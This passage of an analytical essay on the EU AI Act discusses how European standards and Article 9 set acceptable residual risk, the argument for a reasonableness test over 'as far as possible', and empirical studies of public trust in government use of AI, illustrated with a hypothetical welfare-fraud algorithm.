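The draft devotes clause 4.4 to these criteria, with separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Annex C covers fundamental rights, including how to set criteria for interference with them, but it is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and contains no binding requirements. A related draft on quality management, prEN 18286, also has an informative annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights.

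The draft comes close to what Laux and colleagues predicted for the second pathway, a detailed procedure that leaves the provider to decide which risks are acceptable. It falls short of disclosure by default because it is written mainly for providers and none of its headings concerns publishing the criteria. A single figure for acceptable risk across all high-risk systems would make little sense, though, and Laux and colleagues had urged standards bodies not to set one.

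The draft risk management standard has no legal effect yet, so following it today would give the welfare company no legal advantage. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, invited public comments from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, also titled *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The quality management standard is further along. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026, with publication planned for 4 August. In June the catalogue marked both standards as "Not Harmonized", so neither yet gave providers a presumption of conformity.

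Time pressure may narrow participation further. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed delayed AI standards to skip the formal vote if the preceding consultation, the "enquiry", had a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the enquiry remained open to all stakeholders and that the measure was exceptional and temporary. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) reported that, under the same package, small groups of already active experts would finish the drafts. This might be a sensible way to save time on a purely technical standard, but it is harder to defend when the standard determines how companies justify risks to fundamental rights.

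### "As far as possible" or reasonable

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also see a problem with the test itself. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. But a provider can nearly always add another safeguard, so risk reduction has to stop somewhere. Taken literally, the phrase might even require the welfare company to flag nobody, which would prevent wrongful flags but make the software useless.

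Fraser and Bello y Villarino base their case on medical devices, for which EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and ISO later clarified that European law left no room for economic considerations. An association of notified bodies then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, meeting the "state of the art" became evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the "state of the art" means little more than current good practice in industry, which can change for commercial reasons. They give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted from AI to keep up with OpenAI.

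Their alternative is a test of reasonableness, borrowed from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths, but almost nobody thinks it reasonable. The test can also be stricter than "as far as possible", because a system whose benefits are too small may remain unacceptable even after every feasible improvement. To favour caution, they suggest the formula "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can generally omit a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

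Suppose a caseworker could clear most of the 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants by reading each file before the office stopped any payments. Under setting A, the caseworker would have to read 6,500 files. The company and the office would have to show that this work was grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevented, which would be hard if families stood to lose their income.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino think a reasonableness test serves trust better because it makes the trade-off explicit. A company that has to give reasons for its choice can be challenged on them, whereas one that claims to have done everything possible has an incentive to hide where it stopped. Experience with medical devices makes this plausible, though it is evidence of how companies behave, not of how much people trust them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also admit that a reasonableness test makes it easier for a self-interested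 provider to exaggerate costs and play down harms. They would therefore add input from affected groups and guidance from a regulator with political legitimacy.

The enacted Article 9 includes only part of this. Lawmakers replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the Parliament's draft, and asked for "appropriate and targeted" measures. They left out the Parliament's wording that risks must be "reasonably judged" acceptable and its provision for involving external stakeholders where relevant. Article 9 does not require the welfare company to consult any claimants before it chooses between A and B.

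## What research on public trust shows

The European Commission expected rules about risk to make people trust AI and therefore use it. Research on an earlier technology raises doubts about whether trust comes first. People who trust a regulator tend to find the risks it oversees acceptable. Their trust may lead them to accept the risks, or they may form a view of the technology first and judge its regulator accordingly.

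Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two explanations using three datasets on how the British public saw genetically modified (GM) food. Their results favoured the second, because trust in regulation seemed to reflect how acceptable people already found GM food rather than make it acceptable. A general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the link between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability.

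Laux and colleagues argue that if trust in institutions comes first, people have to trust the Act itself before it can make AI's risks acceptable to them. If acceptance comes first, they argue, trust will depend on what AI systems do and on people's wider attitude to AI, which a conformity assessment may hardly affect. If the welfare company passes its assessment, a claimant who thinks the supervisory authority is useless will not be reassured, and one who dislikes automated decisions may think less of the authority for allowing them.

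GM food is an imperfect comparison, because shoppers could try to avoid it, while benefit claimants can't avoid the software a welfare office uses. Survey data can also fit one explanation better than the other without showing what would happen if a regulator behaved differently. Experiments come closer to showing this, and the article's review includes several.

### The review

On 20 April 2022, Laux and colleagues searched the research databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or algorithms, a term for the public sector, and "trust" or a variant of it. They found 541 different papers. Screening the titles, abstracts and keywords reduced these to 109, and reading the main texts left 71. Of these, 38 were mainly normative, meaning that they argued about what AI should be like, and 33 were mainly empirical.

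Three further criteria narrowed the selection. The person who trusts had to be a citizen, the trust had to concern a public institution or rest on one (such as a law), and trust had to be the outcome to be explained. Only 13 normative and nine empirical papers met all three.

The normative papers mostly recommend accountability measures, including impact assessments, checks for bias, explanations of decisions, rights to challenge them, and an independent tribunal or ombudsman. Several also recommend involving citizens in developing or governing public-sector AI. The papers differ on who should impose these measures. Roski and colleagues favour self-governance by the health-care industry, backed by certification, while Kuziemski and Misuraca object that voluntary standards ignore differences in power. In the Act's favour, Laux and colleagues add that without legislation, developers could go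 "framework shopping" and adopt whichever set of principles suited their business.

Some of the papers recommend informed consent, but none of the nine empirical papers tested it, and consent means little when a claimant has no alternative. The normative literature contains many demands for transparency, but also some doubts about it. For example, De Bruijn and colleagues expect explanations to achieve little where people already disagree about what a fair decision would be, because they may distrust the explanation too.

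### Advice from algorithms and decisions by them

The experiments in the review seem to give conflicting results on whether people trust algorithms. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) tested how people used advice when predicting political events and whether offenders would reoffend. Participants trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources, even when they knew little about the algorithm or had heard that humans were just as good at the task. In the version published in 2022, participants gave algorithms more weight than human experts, and gave an expert's decision more weight if the expert had considered an algorithm's advice.

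Kennedy and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Several features that worry scholars, including transparency, had no strong effect on participants' choices. Participants minded more when an algorithm cleared someone who went on to reoffend than when it wrongly predicted a crime. Many criminal justice systems have the opposite priority, so designing an algorithm to please the public could make it less suitable for a court.

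Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted algorithms more if the description used terms related to "big data", which they took as a sign of quality. This supports the worry that trust in AI could be "gameable", because a fashionable label is not evidence of how often an algorithm is right.

Yalcin and colleagues found a less favourable result for algorithms in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2022). In two experiments, with 608 and 1,214 Americans, they asked participants to imagine an agreed divorce. Some read that an experienced judge would decide the case, and others that a fully automated system would. The table gives the average ratings.

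| | Experiment 1: human judge | Experiment 1: algorithm | Experiment 2: human judge | Experiment 2: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 9) | 6.64 | 5.71 | 6.58 | 5.65 |
| Willingness to submit the case (1 to 11) | 8.39 | 5.61 | 8.30 | 5.36 |
| Speed (1 to 9) | 5.70 | 7.24 | 5.84 | 7.12 |
| Cost (1 to 9) | 5.68 | 4.17 | 5.54 | 4.30 |

Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper than a human judge but were much less willing to go to court if it would decide their case. The trust score averaged ratings of the judge's fairness, lack of bias, trustworthiness and predictability, so it measured how trustworthy the judge seemed. Willingness to submit a case is closer to trust in the sense of accepting vulnerability, and it fell much further than the trust score. Participants rated the algorithm as less trustworthy than a human judge, but its score stayed above 5, the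 middle of the scale, so they did not rate it untrustworthy.

Emotional complications in a case, such as a partner's mental health problems, further reduced trust in the algorithm, but technical complications, such as a mortgage and unequal shares of property, did not.

The two sets of results are compatible if people object less to algorithms giving advice than to algorithms making decisions. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list a desire for agency among the reasons why people prefer human decision-makers even when algorithms generally perform better. Someone who weighs an algorithm's forecast still makes the decision, whereas the divorcing couple, like welfare claimants, have to accept the algorithm's decision. But the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Yalcin and colleagues didn't test a judge who works with AI.

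Naomi Aoki's two studies in Japan were closer to ordinary public services. In the first, published in 2020, people's initial trust in a government chatbot was higher for questions about sorting waste or paying tax than for questions about parental support, where a good answer takes judgement and empathy. Telling people that the chatbot would give prompt and consistent answers raised trust only slightly.

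Aoki's second study (2021) was about care plans for people who need nursing care. Respondents who had read that a human remained involved in the decision were more likely to prefer a plan made with AI to one made without it. Explaining why the authorities wanted to use AI made no clear difference. Laux and colleagues rely on this study for their claim that keeping humans in the loop raises trust.

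Better services may not produce trust in government either. Wang and colleagues surveyed Chinese citizens who had just used a tax office's voice robot, "Tax Baby", and found no significant relationship between using it and trusting the government.

### How far the review reaches

Nine studies are a small basis for conclusions about a continent's trust in AI. Two are Aoki's, and another two, by Wang and Lu (2010) and Cho and colleagues (2019), are about electronic government services in general. The search took place seven months before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had knowingly used an AI system. The strict criteria made the papers easier to compare but excluded relevant work, such as a design workshop run by Drobotowicz and colleagues in which citizens asked for transparency, explanations, human involvement and control over their data.

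Laux and colleagues incorrectly state that no study in the reviewed empirical literature had participants from the EU. One of the nine papers, by Drew (2016), reports research that British public bodies carried out while drafting an ethical framework for government data science, and the UK was an EU member until January 2020. If the claim covers all 33 empirical papers, Ploug and colleagues' study of medical AI and Sangers and colleagues' study of skin-cancer apps may also be exceptions, as they may have sampled Danish and Dutch people.

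European evidence also existed outside the review. Helberger and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in the Netherlands and found that they may consider automated decision-makers fairer than human ones. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that their own result differs partly because they asked about a court, while the Dutch survey asked about automated decisions in general. Still, Laux and colleagues were right that the review contained hardly any evidence about the people the Act is supposed to reassure, and none of the nine papers had evidence from the EU's present member states.

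### Testing the assurances

Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest later ran the most direct test of the Commission's reasoning. In the two experiments reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, all the Belgian participants read about three federal AI projects: one to find potholes, one to predict tax fraud, and one to track crowds through their mobile phones so that ambulances could get to the right place. Participants also read about experts' doubts about privacy and the difficulty of knowing why a program reaches a decision.

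A control group read nothing else. The others also read randomly assigned assurances that independent lawyers would supervise the projects, that every decision would be explainable, that trained civil servants would thoroughly review the AI's results before any final decision, or that staff would check each project for discrimination. These assurances resemble several of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

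The assurances made little difference to trust in the projects or support for them. Those about discrimination and data security may have had a small positive effect, but Kleizen and colleagues did not consider it robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better. Those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to share data. One respondent recalled losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date with one of their mother's.

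This evidence comes from the EU, and the comparison between assurances is a true experiment. The link with existing attitudes is only a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign privacy worries. The results weaken the case for both the Commission's hopes and the worry that trust can be gamed, since the promise of human review did not raise trust as it had in Japan. But the participants read only a short text about hypothetical projects, in which the government gave assurances about its own work. An independent certificate or years of good service might raise trust more. Kleizen and colleagues think that ethical guidelines could still help in the long run by preventing scandals.

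Leidorf-Tidå and König suggest in *Designing for trust* that, because most citizens have to rely on regulators to evaluate AI systems, their opinion of the regulator may matter more than their opinion of the system. To explore this, the researchers designed a conjoint experiment on which type of regulatory regime citizens expect to be most effective. Laux and colleagues similarly suggest that the institutions around a judgement of acceptable risk may influence trust more than the judgement itself.

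In a British conjoint experiment, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people about AI that processes applications for visas and parking permits. High accuracy, a right of appeal and greater transparency all made the systems more acceptable and the procedure seem fairer. More human involvement also tended to raise acceptance, although for parking permits people preferred limited human input over broad discretion. Human involvement did little to make up for faults such as inaccuracy, which is reassuring for anyone who worries that a powerless official could make bad software look good.

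These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Belgian ones. A person can prefer a system with a right of appeal to one without and still distrust both. Horvath and colleagues also measured acceptance and perceived fairness rather than trust. For the welfare office, this suggests that an appeals procedure is worth having and that claimants would notice its absence, but that announcing it may not win over people who already distrust the office.

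Openness about risks may even reduce trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, which had left the EU. Each participant read three descriptions, one each about tax, welfare benefits and bail. In each description, either people did the work or AI did it and brought clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also named a risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could properly examine how it reached them.

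Average trust in government was 3.21 when participants read about human work and 3.71 when they read only about the benefits of AI. But reading about the benefits also made them feel more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions. When they also read about a risk, trust fell below its level for human work, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Between 66% and 71% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

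Drew had already warned that public engagement could reduce trust if it highlighted too many hypothetical risks. This complicates the Act's reliance on disclosure, but if a claimant trusts the welfare office less after learning that its decisions are hard to challenge, her trust is better placed. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't test what happens when people learn about a risk together with a safeguard against it, which the Act's duties are meant to provide.

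One case suggests that changing an institution's conduct can work better than reassuring people about its software. In *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) studied Revenue NSW, the agency that collects fines and taxes in the Australian state of New South Wales. The agency had automated the seizure of money from debtors' bank accounts, and the number of seizure orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% succeeded. Many people complained, and the state's ombudsman concluded that removing human discretion from the process was unlawful.

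In 2018 the agency introduced an AI system to identify debtors who were likely to be vulnerable and protect them from automatic seizure. A caseworker contacts each person the system flags and can offer alternatives to payment, such as drug rehabilitation. The system became widely accepted, even though another automated debt scheme, the federal government's "Robodebt", had recently damaged trust in government technology. Smith and colleagues attribute this acceptance to factors including the agency's concern for its customers, honesty, testing and use of human discretion.

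Their evidence comes from documents and from interviews with people who built, ran or oversaw the system or represented affected citizens. They did not measure how much debtors trusted the system, and they chose the case because it had gone well. The case is still a useful contrast to the Belgian experiments, because the agency changed what happened to people in debt as well as what it told them.

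### Confidence in regulation

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 Portuguese survey study that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important elements for trust in public-sector AI. The Belgian experiments, however, cast doubt on whether telling people about such measures has much effect. Many people may not know about them anyway, since *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of German survey data from 2023, cites early evidence that awareness of the Act is uneven.

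The broadest survey comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies inside and outside the EU. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports what people in 2025 expected from government use of AI. Respondents rated their confidence in six outcomes from 0 to 10, and on average 35% gave none of them a score above 5. That figure includes people who chose the neutral score of 5 or answered "don't know", so not all of them expected AI to fail.

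Respondents were most confident about better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%). Fewer expected the outcomes closest to the Act's concerns: humans keeping control of critical decisions (37%), fair treatment (35%), transparency (34%) and the protection of personal data (32%). In an earlier OECD survey, from 2024, 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when this was safe and trustworthy.

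The best support for the Commission is that people who thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people. No other opinion about government was as strongly linked to confidence in the outcomes, and the difference was about as large as that between people who could explain AI to others and people who didn't know what it was. Across the OECD, 42% held this opinion about regulation.

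The OECD calls this the variable with "the greatest effect" on attitudes, but its analysis compares answers within one survey and cannot establish causation. One reason for caution is the OECD's finding that people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident in 0.39 more AI outcomes, although climate policy has no obvious bearing on whether a government chatbot will be fair. The OECD itself suggests that such answers may reflect a general opinion of the government's competence. That would fit Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding that broad feelings shape specific judgements about risk, though here the feelings would be about the government rather than the technology.

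Confidence in regulation also varied widely between countries covered by the AI Act, from 56% in Finland to 26% in Latvia. The question was about national governments rather than the Act, whose duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. But national authorities have to enforce the Act, and public trust in them will differ greatly from country to country.
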